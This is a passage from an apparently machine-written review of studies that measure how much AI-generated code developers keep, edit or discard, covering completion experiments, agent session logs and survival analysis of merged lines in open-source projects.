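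Davalos and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether the timing of edits could reveal that a student had handed a whole assignment to an AI. They found that AI code arrives in large chunks, with an average of 188 characters added in intervals when a programmer used AI and 51 in other intervals. Their classifier identified simulated cases of wholesale pasting almost perfectly, but often confused ordinary AI-assisted work with unassisted work. Timing alone is therefore a poor way to identify code from an assistant if the editor didn't record its source.

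The programming data came from an experiment with 243 people, 80% of them computer science students, reported in *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some had inline completion, some a chat assistant and some no AI. The table compares the experiment's figures for inline completion with those from the other two studies.

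| | Sahoo and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Davalos and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Returning users of an Ansible tool | Developers using an editor extension | Mostly students in a timed experiment |
| Models | One small specialised model | 20 models, up to February 2025 | Code Llama and GPT-3.5 |
| Measure | Edits found by comparing lines | Original characters remaining | Runs of 20 characters remaining |
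| Endpoint | Later version of the file | 15 minutes for abandonment | End of the task |
| Intact or unedited | 60.6% | No single figure | 13.7% |
| Deleted or discarded | 18.2% | 31% | 62.2% |

Different definitions of survival probably explain part of the gap. Davalos and Zhang counted how many of an accepted suggestion's runs of 20 consecutive characters, including overlapping ones, were still present at the end of the task. A small edit breaks every run that overlaps it. The 300-character function contains 281 such runs, and renaming one `tax` breaks about 22 of them, so six renames leave about half. DECODE's formula would put the same function at 96%. A heavily rewritten suggestion may keep hardly any 20-character runs and appear to have been discarded, whereas DECODE's filter may remove the rewritten version from the data.

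The experiment's design also made people more likely to accept code they would not keep. The assistant had no information about the task unless the participant typed a description into the editor. The researchers varied the maximum length of suggestions at random, and participants complained about suggestions that stopped partway through a function. Mozannar and colleagues note that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it.

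The extra deletions may have more to do with the state of the work when retention was measured than with how much time had passed. By the end of a task, participants had usually been trying to make their code pass a set of tests, so they had a reason to delete anything that didn't work. A developer 15 minutes into a larger project may not have tested the code yet. A longer wait is an unlikely explanation because participants took about six minutes on average to complete a task, compared with the 15 minutes that DECODE uses for early abandonment.

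Davalos and Zhang regard their result as consistent with DECODE, which they describe as containing 53,600 edit histories. DECODE contains 5,831 histories, and 53,600 is the number of before-and-after pairs. Both studies show that developers often discard code soon after accepting it, but the difference between 31% and 62.2% does not measure how much faster students discard suggestions. Researchers would have to apply the same formula to both datasets to measure that.

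The figures for code and prose are also hard to compare. The 92.8% for prose is a share of characters, while the 13.7% for code is a share of whole suggestions. In the example of the renamed function, a single edit gives 96% by the first measure and 0% by the second. The 62.2% of code suggestions that programmers discarded is better evidence of a real difference. Davalos and Zhang suggest that the difference may arise because faulty code fails when run, whereas a weak paragraph produces no error message. They offer this only as a possibility because the writers and programmers also differed in their tasks and in the length of the suggestions they saw.

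Mozannar and colleagues had already measured retention in the same experiment by checking whether each accepted suggestion was still exactly present after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger Code Llama model were retained more often than those from the smaller Code Llama. People using the two stronger models also finished tasks more than a minute faster on average than people without AI, while the smaller model saved no time. Acceptance rate ranked the models differently, with the larger Code Llama last at 5%, behind the smaller one at 9%. Retention therefore matched the time savings better than acceptance rate did, although there were only three models to compare. Participants who accepted just 5% of suggestions may also have been choosing only the best ones, which would raise retention.

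### When fewer edits are a bad sign

High retention may also mean that the developer has missed a mistake. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave this warning in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, after an experiment with 30 programmers at a large technology company. The programmers had up to 10 minutes for each of three short tasks. Each task started from an erroneous completion by Codex, the model behind early versions of Copilot.

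The researchers tested whether highlighting doubtful code would help people find errors. One version of the tool had no highlights, another highlighted tokens that Codex had generated with low probability, and a third highlighted tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had edited. A token counted as surviving if the programmer did not edit it, delete it or comment it out.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Often-edited tokens |
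|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that survived | 79.3% | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The differences in overall survival and in tests passed were not statistically significant, but highlighting changed where people made their edits. With the third version of the tool, 35.3% of highlighted tokens survived, compared with 87.1% of the others. When the same tokens were not highlighted, 53.5% survived. The highlights directed programmers towards code that was more likely to need changing, but this effect is barely visible in an overall retention rate.

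People also added fewer characters with the third version, possibly because it saved them work. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that programmers might also add less if a tool led them to believe that wrong code was right. They doubt this happened, because the share of tests passed was highest with the third version. They advise reading edit counts alongside other measures, such as accuracy.

In one of their tasks, the program had to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's version added an unwanted zero to every answer. Deleting one character from the code made it pass all the tests, but it still failed in one special case that the tests did not cover. Eight of the 30 programmers made this mistake, with and without highlights. A version with only that character deleted would score close to 100% for retention by tokens or characters despite the remaining error.

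## Survival of agent-written code into the commit

Git doesn't record which lines of a commit an agent wrote, so anyone who wants to measure commit survival has to log the agent's edits as they happen or try to recognise them afterwards.

### Recording the agent's edits

FlightRecorder, the research extension for Copilot, reads Copilot's log. Whenever the log records an accepted completion or an agent edit, FlightRecorder saves a snapshot of the affected files. Agents often make many edits in quick succession, so the extension waits for a pause and combines them into one snapshot. A researcher can then compare successive snapshots to see which event introduced each character.

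This fails when an agent changes files in a way the log doesn't record. Dick and colleagues tested the extension on 18 computer science students, who spent an hour on a Python project alone or in pairs, and obtained valid data from 16 of them. In one group, the agent edited files through terminal commands instead of the editor's edit tool for half an hour, which left a gap in the recording. Anyone who relied on the snapshots alone could mistake the agent's code from that period for the student's.

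*SWE-chat*, the collection of agent sessions from public projects, relies on Entire, a tool that launched publicly in February 2026. According to Entire's *Core concepts*, the tool saves temporary checkpoints on the developer's computer while the agent works. When the developer or the agent commits, Entire stores a permanent checkpoint with the conversation transcript and adds the checkpoint's identifier to the commit message. To separate the developer's work from the agent's, Entire records what the developer changed before each agent run, adds up those edits at the commit and compares them with the agent's. It can then label the commit with a figure such as "73% agent (146/200 lines)".

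That figure involves some guesswork. If a developer adds lines to a file and then removes lines from it, Entire counts the removals against the developer's own lines first, according to Danjou's *How Entire works under the hood*. The agent's count will therefore be too high if a developer adds five lines and deletes five of the agent's.

Entire also does not try to track individual lines permanently. It explains that lines move, split and merge, and that developers often rewrite the commit history, for example by squashing several commits into one. Its command for looking up a line's origin returns the whole commit's label, so a line the developer corrected by hand in an agent's commit still appears as AI-written.

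*Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that saves the files just before and just after each agent edit, follows every line through the later history, and repairs its links when a developer rewrites a commit. When a developer changes a block the agent wrote, the tool still credits the agent if the new version scores above 0.75 for similarity to the old one. The score is BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and comes from machine translation research.

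Albu and colleagues showed screenshots of five cases to 24 people, most of them with at most two years of professional experience. In four of the cases, more than 83% agreed with the tool's label. But participants thought the choice between "human" and "agent" was too simple for code that an agent wrote and a developer later modified, and asked for layers of authorship instead.

### When there is no recording

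Most public code has no such record, so researchers usually look for signatures, such as an agent's account name or a line in the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Claude Code and Cursor let users remove these signatures, and Microsoft changed VS Code's default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. The number of signed commits can therefore rise or fall even when agents write the same amount of code.

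The undercount can be large. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the code, a set of computer-checked mathematical proofs, but only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28.4%) show any sign of an agent.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the signatures and trained detectors on what was left. The best detector gave a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. But signed agent commits made up only 5.9% of the test data, and at that share no more than a third of the commits that a detector flagged were labelled as an agent's. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since the study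 labelled a commit "human" if it had no recognised signature.

The detectors also relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. These features provide little of the information about individual lines that a survival measure needs.

### Replaying a session

Baumann and colleagues reconstructed each session from its log to find out how much of an agent's work developers discard. Entire's percentage doesn't measure this, because a commit can be 100% agent-written even if the developer threw away nine-tenths of what the agent produced.

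The method starts with each file as it was in the previous commit and marks every line as "base". It then applies the agent's file edits one at a time, in the order they happened. After each edit, it compares the new version of the file with the old one and marks any added line as "agent". It also records when the agent deletes or replaces one of its own earlier lines. At the end, it compares the reconstructed file with the version in the developer's commit and counts how many of the agent's lines remain.

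This gives two versions of commit survival, which differ only in the denominator:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent produced

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines in the file after the agent's last edit

Suppose the online shop's agent writes 100 lines to handle foreign deliveries. The developer says prices should be in the customer's currency, and the agent replaces 20 of the lines. The agent has now produced 120 lines, of which 100 are in the file. The developer deletes 40 and commits the other 60. Coding efficiency is 60/120, or 50%, and the code survival rate is 60/100, or 60%. If the developer also writes 20 lines, the commit has 80 new lines and is 75% agent-written.

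Coding efficiency counts the agent's rewriting as waste, but some rewriting is useful. Baumann and colleagues say that agents typically overwrite their own code after the user pushes back. Agents also correct mistakes they find by running tests. Leith's *Between the Commits* (2026) studied the complete logs of Claude writing a 21,000-line program over several weeks. It found that 14.3% of the times Claude generated code, the code contained a real error that Claude's own tests later caught. Claude fixed these errors before committing, so they don't appear in the project's history. An agent that skipped the tests and committed the errors would have had a higher coding efficiency.

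The definition of "produced" also matters, because agents write a lot of code that isn't meant to be kept. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, examined 1.36 million lines written by one developer's agents and found that 25.8% belonged to probes, short programs that an agent runs once to find something out and does not save. The shop's agent might write one to see what format the courier's website uses for prices. SWE-chat's replay follows edits to files, so a probe typed straight into the terminal doesn't lower coding efficiency. A measure that counted every line of code in the log would give a much lower figure for the same work.

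### From 44% to 59% in five months

The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions, and the September release has almost 18,000. Both ratios rose by about 15 percentage points:

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Code survival rate | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| Agent's lines that the developer deleted | 42.2% | 29.8% |
| Agent's lines that the agent overwrote | 9.3% | 8.1% |
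| Sessions clearly matched to a commit | 48.6% | 47.7% |
| Sessions from Entire's own project | Under 20% | 16% |

The third and fourth rows are shares of everything the agent produced. They show that most of the improvement came from developers deleting less, while agents rewrote their own code almost as often as before.

Agents may have become better at writing code that developers want, since new models came out during these months, but the people and projects in the sample also changed. The September release covers sessions from January onwards, so roughly a third of them were already in the April release. If every session counted equally, the newer ones would need an efficiency of about 67% to raise the average from 44.3% to 59.4%. That is a large increase for sessions only a few months apart, which is a reason to suspect that the newly added developers work differently.

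One known difference is how much of the code developers leave to the agent. Baumann and colleagues divide sessions into three modes according to who wrote the committed lines. In human-only sessions the agent wrote none of them, though it may have answered questions or helped to find a bug. In "vibe coding" it wrote at least 99%, and collaborative sessions are those in between. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to more than half in recent months. The April release gives these figures by mode:

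| April 2026 | Share of sessions | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 22.7% | – | – |
| Collaborative | 36.5% | 38.2% | 44.1% |
| Vibe coding | 40.8% | 59.0% | 64.6% |

Developers keep more of the agent's code when vibe coding, so a shift towards it would raise the average even if agents had not improved. But if every session in April had been vibe coding, efficiency would have been 59.0%, still slightly below the September figure. A shift therefore can't explain the whole increase, and efficiency must also have risen within at least one mode.

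The gap between the modes also doesn't show that vibe coding produces better code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may suit the developer better in vibe-coding sessions, or the developer may check it less. The definition of vibe coding contributes to the gap too, because it excludes the sessions with the most rewriting by hand. If a developer replaces a tenth of the agent's code with their own, the session counts as collaborative.

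The rise from 44.3% to 59.4% reflects changes in both the models and who used them and for what. A fairer test of progress would follow the same developers on the same projects as they moved from one model to the next, and would record how carefully they reviewed the code.

### Security findings

If developers check less when vibe coding, more faults should get through. Baumann and colleagues looked for one kind of fault with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security weaknesses. They scanned each project before and after every commit and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared in the files that the commit changed. These are the April results per 1,000 added lines:

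| | Findings introduced | Findings fixed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Vibe coding | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| All commits | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced findings at about nine times the human-only rate, and their net increase in findings was six times as high. So the code that developers kept most readily also had the most findings per line, which is evidence against treating survival as a sign of quality.

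The size of the gap is much less certain. Assuming the bottom row pools the same commits as the others, its value of 0.11 is possible only if vibe coding contributed at most about 6% of the added lines, even though it made up 41% of sessions. The other commits must then have been much larger. Some may have contained data files or copied libraries, which add thousands of lines with few findings and make the human rate look low.

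A Semgrep finding is also a warning, not a proven vulnerability. In the September release, 33% of the findings introduced come from one rule, which flags automated workflows that refer to an outside component by a version label its owner can later move to different code. Another 13% come from a rule about building file paths from unchecked input in JavaScript. Both warnings are reasonable, but these two rules account for almost half the findings, and a project without such workflows or without JavaScript would have far fewer. Comparing the modes within the same project and type of file would show more clearly whether the agent was responsible.

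### Sessions and lines that the ratios miss

When a developer abandons an agent's work without committing, Entire makes no permanent checkpoint, so SWE-chat doesn't include the session. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that most failed sessions are missing for this reason and that their figures are probably too favourable. Nobody knows how many sessions are missing. If abandoned sessions produced a quarter as many lines as the recorded ones, including them would lower the September coding efficiency from 59.4% to 47.5%. That correction would be almost as large as the improvement since April. A change in how often developers abandon sessions could also produce an apparent trend by itself.

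Even among recorded sessions, the ratios cover only the 47.7% that Baumann and colleagues could match clearly to committed code. Matching is difficult when a session leads to several commits or several sessions contribute to the same commit. The excluded sessions probably include more of the long or overlapping work, such as a developer running two agents at once. Excluding them could raise or lower the average, because long tasks give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes but may also be done more often by the developers who use agents best.

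The sample is narrow in other ways. Sixteen per cent of sessions come from Entire's own codebase, whose developers are unusually familiar with coding agents. Leith examined the 205 projects in SWE-chat in August 2026 and found that half had no more than eight recorded sessions and 17.6% had only one. Leith also found that 117 of the projects had no AI-authored commits, although all of them had logged agent sessions. Some of those developers may have used the agent only for advice, while others probably committed its code under their own names.

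The replay also errs in the opposite direction when a developer moves the agent's function to another file or rewrites it in a different form, because it counts the original lines as deleted even though the idea has survived. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions and found that the code reappeared in some form in eight. Developers deleted 29.8% of what agents produced, so if deletions were of similar size, correcting for this error would add about 2.4 percentage points to coding efficiency. With only 100 checks, the true share could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would add 4.5 points, though missing sessions could easily have a larger effect.

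### Code from chat conversations

Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, followed computer science students who built a web application in teams over four months in the winter of 2023–24. The students worked in an older way than with agents: they could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 for help but had to move any code into the project themselves.

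Each team received one of three versions. The first was an ordinary chatbot. The second automatically gave the model information about the project and the student's stated goals for the conversation. The third suggested follow-up questions and better-worded prompts. The researchers picked from each group 50 conversations in which the chatbot had produced code, then searched the project's history by hand to see what had happened to that code.

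| | Ordinary chatbot | Added context | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with code that reached a commit | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| Share of that code later changed | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| Average days until a change | 18.7 | 8.7 | 20.2 |
| Students' rating of helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Students' rating of productivity (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The group with added context committed code from the most conversations, yet gave the chatbot the lowest ratings and changed its code soonest. Wittig and colleagues suggest that these students were dissatisfied with code they had already added to the project and then had to fix. If so, the higher commit rate was a sign of more work to come. But the evidence is thin, because this group did not differ significantly from the ordinary chatbot group in commit rate or in days until the code was changed, after correction for multiple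 comparisons.

Across all three groups, students later changed 74% of the generated code that they had committed, after 15.4 days on average. That figure is high, but the students were novices building their first substantial application, and they used a model that is now several generations old. Most parts of a four-month project also change as it grows.

The commit rates are not comparable with SWE-chat's ratios. A conversation counts here if any of its code reached a commit, even if the student discarded most of it. The researchers also selected only conversations with more than two prompts, which leaves out those where the student needed only one or two answers.

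### Who agrees to be recorded

These studies need people's permission to see unfinished work, and the terms of that permission affect the results. Wittig and colleagues obtained the students' informed consent, replaced their names with codes and let them stop at any time without affecting their course. The analysis of conversations and code covers 64 of the 93 students who started. It excludes seven who had no conversations about the project, 19 who had sent fewer than ten prompts and three who had sent far more than anyone else. Someone who tried the chatbot, found it useless and went back to writing code alone would probably be among the 19. Replies to the monthly survey also fell, from 47 in the first month to 13 in the last, so the later ratings come mainly from students who still wanted to use the chatbot.

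Developers in SWE-chat had agreed to install Entire and publish their session logs, which Baumann and colleagues later found by searching GitHub. They used only projects whose licences permit redistribution, and Stanford's ethics board judged the study exempt. Because the developers had not joined an experiment, taking part in one could not have changed how they behaved. But the sample is limited to developers who are comfortable with strangers reading their conversations with an agent, and it excludes companies' private code, where agents may have to deal with old, undocumented systems.

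Before release, the researchers remove names, email addresses, passwords and similar details from the conversations, and they do not collect images that users attach to prompts. Removing names is unlikely to affect a count of surviving lines, but the missing images make it harder to understand why code did not survive, because a developer may report a broken page with a screenshot and hardly any text.

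Some privacy protections remove evidence that a survival measure needs. FlightRecorder lets developers start and stop recording, so they can leave out a session they expect to go badly. Tracybot keeps complete snapshots on the developer's computer until the commit, then shares only those for committed files and deletes the rest, because they may contain private data or failed experiments. Developers have good reason to want this, and some evaluators of Tracybot warned that companies could use such records to monitor their staff. But a researcher who receives the shared record cannot count the files that the agent wrote and the developer threw away.

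## Survival of merged code over months

Once developers merge code into a public project, researchers can follow it through Git's history without recording anyone's session. Churn and post-merge survival both use this history. Churn counts only changes made before a fixed deadline, while post-merge survival measures how long each merged line lasts. The assistant wrote seven lines of the online shop's delivery function, and nobody changed them in their first two weeks, so their two-week churn is 0%. Two of the lines survived about four months, one survived eight months, and the other four survived longer, though how much longer is still unknown.

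### GitClear's churn reports

The debate about churn and AI began with GitClear, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Its report *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) examined 153 million changed lines and projected that churn would double in 2024 compared with 2021. It counted a line as churn if a developer reverted or updated it less than two weeks after writing it. That can include rewriting during code review, whereas post-merge survival is measured only from the merge. According to DevClass, two-thirds of the data came from companies that had agreed to share it anonymously and the rest from open-source projects, mostly those of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. A year later, GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* covered 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024 and again found rising short-term churn.

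Both reports combine all the code in these projects, so a rise in churn doesn't show whether the assistants' code churns more than the developers'. Suppose a company's churn rises from 4% to 6% while assistants go from writing none of its code to writing a quarter. If the developers' code still churns at 4%, the assistants' code must churn at 12%, because three-quarters of 4% plus a quarter of 12% is 6%. But the total would also be 6% if both kinds of code churned at 6%, perhaps because the company started a product whose requirements keep changing, or if the developers' code churned at 7% and the assistants' at 3%. Measured churn can also rise because developers commit more often, which leaves more of their rewriting in the history.

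GitClear's next major report, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), used individual developers' usage records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to compare 2,172 developer-weeks from the last four months of 2025. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, while non-users churned 9. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* summarises this as nine times more churn, but that compares line counts, and regular users also had 4.2 times the output. Relative to output, their churn was about 2.2 times as high.

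Even the smaller figure comes from comparing different people. Harding points out that heavy users are more often senior engineers or work at start-ups, and that developers may turn to AI most in their busiest weeks. When he compared regular users with themselves a year earlier, their output had risen by about 25%, so most of the fourfold gap had other causes, which may also explain some of the churn gap. The records also show how much a developer used AI that week, not which lines the AI wrote, so the developer may have typed the churned lines by hand. Harding adds that churn has many causes besides bad code, such as indecision about what the product should do.

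LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes a newer analysis by GitClear and its partner GitKraken, covering 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total. Duplicated code rose by 81%, and changes to code untouched for over a year fell by 74%. Churn, which had started the debate, rose "only somewhat", Harding told LeadDev.

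GitClear has a commercial interest in these results. It asks readers of the 2025 report for a business email address and job title, and in the January 2026 report it offers to produce the same data for the reader's own team. Harding acknowledges that the company's earlier findings were closer to the AI sceptics' view and says its main incentive is to argue for continued measurement, which is what it sells. Both alarming and encouraging results can persuade a manager to buy measurement software, so this interest doesn't clearly bias the results for or against AI, but it is a good reason to look for independent studies that track the lines of code the assistant wrote.

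### Lines that outlast the study

Such studies need a way to handle lines that are still unmodified when data collection ends. A line merged in April and untouched in December has lasted at least eight months, but its full lifespan is unknown. Excluding lines like this would discard the most durable code, and treating December as the end of the line's life would understate its lifespan.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it. The method uses the time to an event, here the time from a line's merge to its first modification. If observation stops before the line is modified, statisticians call the line right-censored, meaning they know only that its survival time is longer than the observation period.

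Suppose a researcher follows 10 merged lines. Developers modify two of them on day 10. Three others were merged only 20 days before the study ended, so the researcher can't observe them after day 20. On day 30, someone modifies one of the remaining five.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, gives the probability that a line is still unmodified at each point. At every time t<sub>i</sub> when developers modify something, the researcher divides the number of lines modified, d<sub>i</sub>, by the number still unmodified and under observation just before, n<sub>i</sub>. The estimate at time t is the product of the surviving shares up to then:

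S(t) = ∏ (1 − d<sub>i</sub> / n<sub>i</sub>), over all t<sub>i</sub> ≤ t.

| Day | Lines under observation | Modified | Lost to observation | Surviving share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 3 | – | 0.80 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 | 0.80 × 4/5 = 0.64 |

A simple count gives 0.70, because developers modified three of the 10 lines, but it assumes the three lost lines were still intact on day 30. Dropping the lost lines gives four out of seven, or 0.57, but ignores the 20 days they survived. The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes those 20 days, then assumes the lost lines had the same risk of change afterward as the five that remained. One of those five changed on day 30, so on average 0.6 of the three lost lines would also have changed, leaving 6.4 of the original 10, or 0.64.

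This works only if the lines lost to follow-up face the same risk as the others. In a study with a fixed closing date, the lines merged last have the shortest follow-up. If they came from a newer and better model, the later part of the curve would describe the older model.

### The hazard ratio

To compare agent-written lines with human-written ones, researchers often use a method that the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972. It is based on the hazard, the rate at which developers modify lines at a given moment, among lines that are still unmodified. The hazard for a line is

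h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × e<sup>βx</sup>,

where x is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a person's. The baseline h<sub>0</sub>(t) can rise and fall in any way, for example with a burst of edits just after the merge. Dividing the agent's hazard by the human one cancels the baseline and leaves e<sup>β</sup>, the hazard ratio. A ratio below 1 means that developers modify the agent's lines later. Researchers can add further terms for things such as the size of the pull request.

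The estimate compares each modified line with all the lines that could have been modified at that moment. If the agent wrote half of the lines still unmodified, but only a third of the modifications are to its lines, the hazard ratio is 0.5. But halving the hazard doesn't halve the share of lines modified. If 64% of human lines are unmodified after 30 days and the ratio is 0.5 throughout, the share for the agent is 0.64<sup>0.5</sup>, or 80%, so developers have modified 20% of the agent's lines and 36% of the human ones.

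### Agent code in 215 projects

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) applied these methods to public code. The revised version follows 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source projects. Every project has both agent and human pull requests, so the study can compare the two within each project.

The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 900,000 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. AIDev attributes a whole pull request to an agent based on signs such as the account that opened it, the prefix of the branch name or a line naming the agent as co-author. These signs show that an agent was involved but not who wrote each line.

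Rahman and Shihab therefore audited 325 merged agent pull requests, reading each to see who had made its substantive changes. They judged that the agent alone had made them in 67.1%, the agent and a person together in 21.8%, and a person in 6.2%, with the rest unclear. A second person labelled 100 of the pull requests and agreed closely. Excluding the pull requests labelled human hardly changed the result.

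The audit supports the study's attribution of whole pull requests better than its attribution of individual lines. In the mixed fifth of pull requests, the study counts every line as the agent's, including any that a developer added. Some pull requests in the human group may also contain undisclosed AI code. Both errors make the two groups more alike, so they would tend to hide a real difference.

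The study measures a line's survival from when its pull request is merged until a later commit changes or deletes the line. Any edit counts, even a change of spacing. Lines still untouched on 31 December 2025 are censored. AIDev's last pull requests date from 1 August that year, so every line had at least five months of follow-up. The study leaves out generated files and vendored code (other people's code copied into the project) because developers usually replace such files whole. Leaving out vendored code strongly affects the comparison because 34.1% of the human lines were in vendored folders, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines.

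The main analysis compares agent lines only with human lines in the same project and gives each pull request equal weight. By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines on this basis. Rahman and Shihab also split the agents into Devin and four "supervised" assistants, which a developer directs and reviews:

| Hazard ratio against human lines | Each pull request counts equally | Each line counts equally |
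|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Devin | 0.95 | 1.06 |

In the left-hand column, the results for all agents and for supervised assistants are statistically significant, but Devin's result is not. No result in the right-hand column is significant. The supervised result comes mainly from Copilot and Codex, since Cursor and Claude Code each contributed fewer than 50 pull requests.

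### Counting pull requests or lines

Rahman and Shihab weight pull requests equally because a few enormous ones supply much of the code. The largest human-written one added more than 34,000 lines, excluding vendored files. If every line counted equally, that pull request would have more than 3,400 times the influence of a 10-line repair, and one decision to reorganise it could shift the human average. To avoid this, they divide each line's weight by the number of lines in its pull request.

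Equal weighting is a sensible way to measure what happens to the code in a typical pull request, but a team that wants to know how much code it will have to rewrite next year may care more about the typical line. For the supervised assistants, the two estimates are close, at 0.76 and 0.80. The main difference is that the line-weighted estimate is less certain, because a few large pull requests dominate the comparison and leave much less evidence. Devin's estimate moves from one side of 1 to the other with the change in weighting. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that it is also less stable than the supervised assistants' estimate under other changes of method.

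Differences in merge dates also weaken Devin's figure. The supervised assistants' pull requests were typically merged in June 2025, and the human and Devin ones in April. Among pull requests merged from 16 May onwards, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.61, so its code also lasts longer than human code. Rahman and Shihab suggest that a developer who starts a Copilot or Codex task and reviews the result may feel more responsible for it than a team does for Devin's work. They didn't measure responsibility, and the dates alone could explain the difference between Devin and the others.

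Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines in 182 projects over a later period, from May 2025 to May 2026. They also compared code within projects, but they grouped all agents together. Their hazard ratio of 1.11 was not significantly different from 1. Neither study therefore finds that agent code as a whole is modified significantly sooner, and the evidence that it lasts longer comes from the equally weighted analysis of mostly Copilot and Codex code.

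### The version of January 2026

The first version of *Will It Survive?* made the stronger claim that agent code survives significantly longer than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.842 across 210,184 lines in 201 projects. Developers had modified 53.9% of agent lines and 69.3% of human lines. Devin was the exception, with 71.7% of its lines modified. Rahman and Shihab attributed this at the time to autonomous agents writing more experimental code.

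The revised ratio of 0.83 comes from a different comparison than the January result, so it does not directly confirm it. The January analysis put all the projects into one model, adjusted for features such as popularity and number of contributors, and counted every line equally. In such a model, an agent used mostly in projects where little code changes could look good for that reason alone. The revised study reports a ratio of 0.76 from a similar analysis of its own data, with vendored code included. Restricting that analysis to comparisons within the same project raises the ratio to 0.92, and the difference is no longer significant.

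The share of human lines modified also fell by half between the versions, from 69.3% to 34.5%, although both follow the code to the same date. Leaving out vendored files accounts for part of the drop. Another possible reason is that the January version identified a line partly by its number in the file, so it may have counted some lines as modified when a developer had only inserted lines above them.

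### Whether agent code is disposable

Both versions test the "disposable code" hypothesis, prompted by GitClear's reports, that developers merge an agent's code quickly and then modify or delete it soon afterwards. If the hypothesis were true, the hazard ratio would be above 1, most clearly in the first weeks.

The ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days. In that time, developers modified 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 9.6% of human lines and 12.0% of Devin's. Over the first 90 days, agent lines stayed unmodified for an average of only 0.8 days longer than human lines, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared after that, so a study that measured only two-week churn would have missed it. The overall ratio of 0.83 averages almost no difference early on with a larger one later.

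Modification is broader than disposal, because renaming a variable counts as much as deleting a function. Rahman and Shihab therefore also counted a block of added lines as modified only once developers had changed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it. Agent code still lasted longer at every threshold, with ratios between 0.80 and 0.86. Developers also changed agent and human code for much the same reasons. This is fairly good evidence against the hypothesis for the code in the study, though Devin's first two weeks fit the hypothesis slightly better than the rest.

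The evidence that agent code is more durable is weaker, partly because survival depends heavily on where code is placed. About a quarter of the difference in survival between agent and human lines disappears after accounting for which files the pull requests changed. Supervised assistants also put 35.6% of their lines in test files, compared with 24.1% for people, and developers tend to leave tests unchanged for longer.

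Rahman and Shihab found the same pattern when they tried to predict which files containing agent code developers would later modify. A model based on the words in the code ranked a modified file above an unmodified one 70% of the time. A simpler model based only on the file's size and recent changes did so 78% of the time. Within a file, the first model was no better at identifying the lines that would change than a rule that picked the longest lines.

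The study also includes only code that passed review. If reviewers reject weak agent code more often than weak human code, the merged agent code will be better than what agents usually write, and its survival will be a poor guide to how long the rest would last. Developers also discard much of an agent's work before review, as the SWE-chat sessions show. Project maintainers may reasonably care only about merged code, but that code could last as long as human code even when developers have thrown away much of what the agent wrote.

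## How measurement choices change survival results

Studies of merged code disagree about whether agent code lasts as long as human code, but they also measure survival differently. To test how much the method matters, Rahman and colleagues took the agent code from the 215 projects in their earlier study, *Will It Survive?*, and compared it with human code in 88 ways. Almost all the comparisons gave results in the same direction for the four supervised assistants (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), but the result for Devin depended on the method.

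### The specification curve

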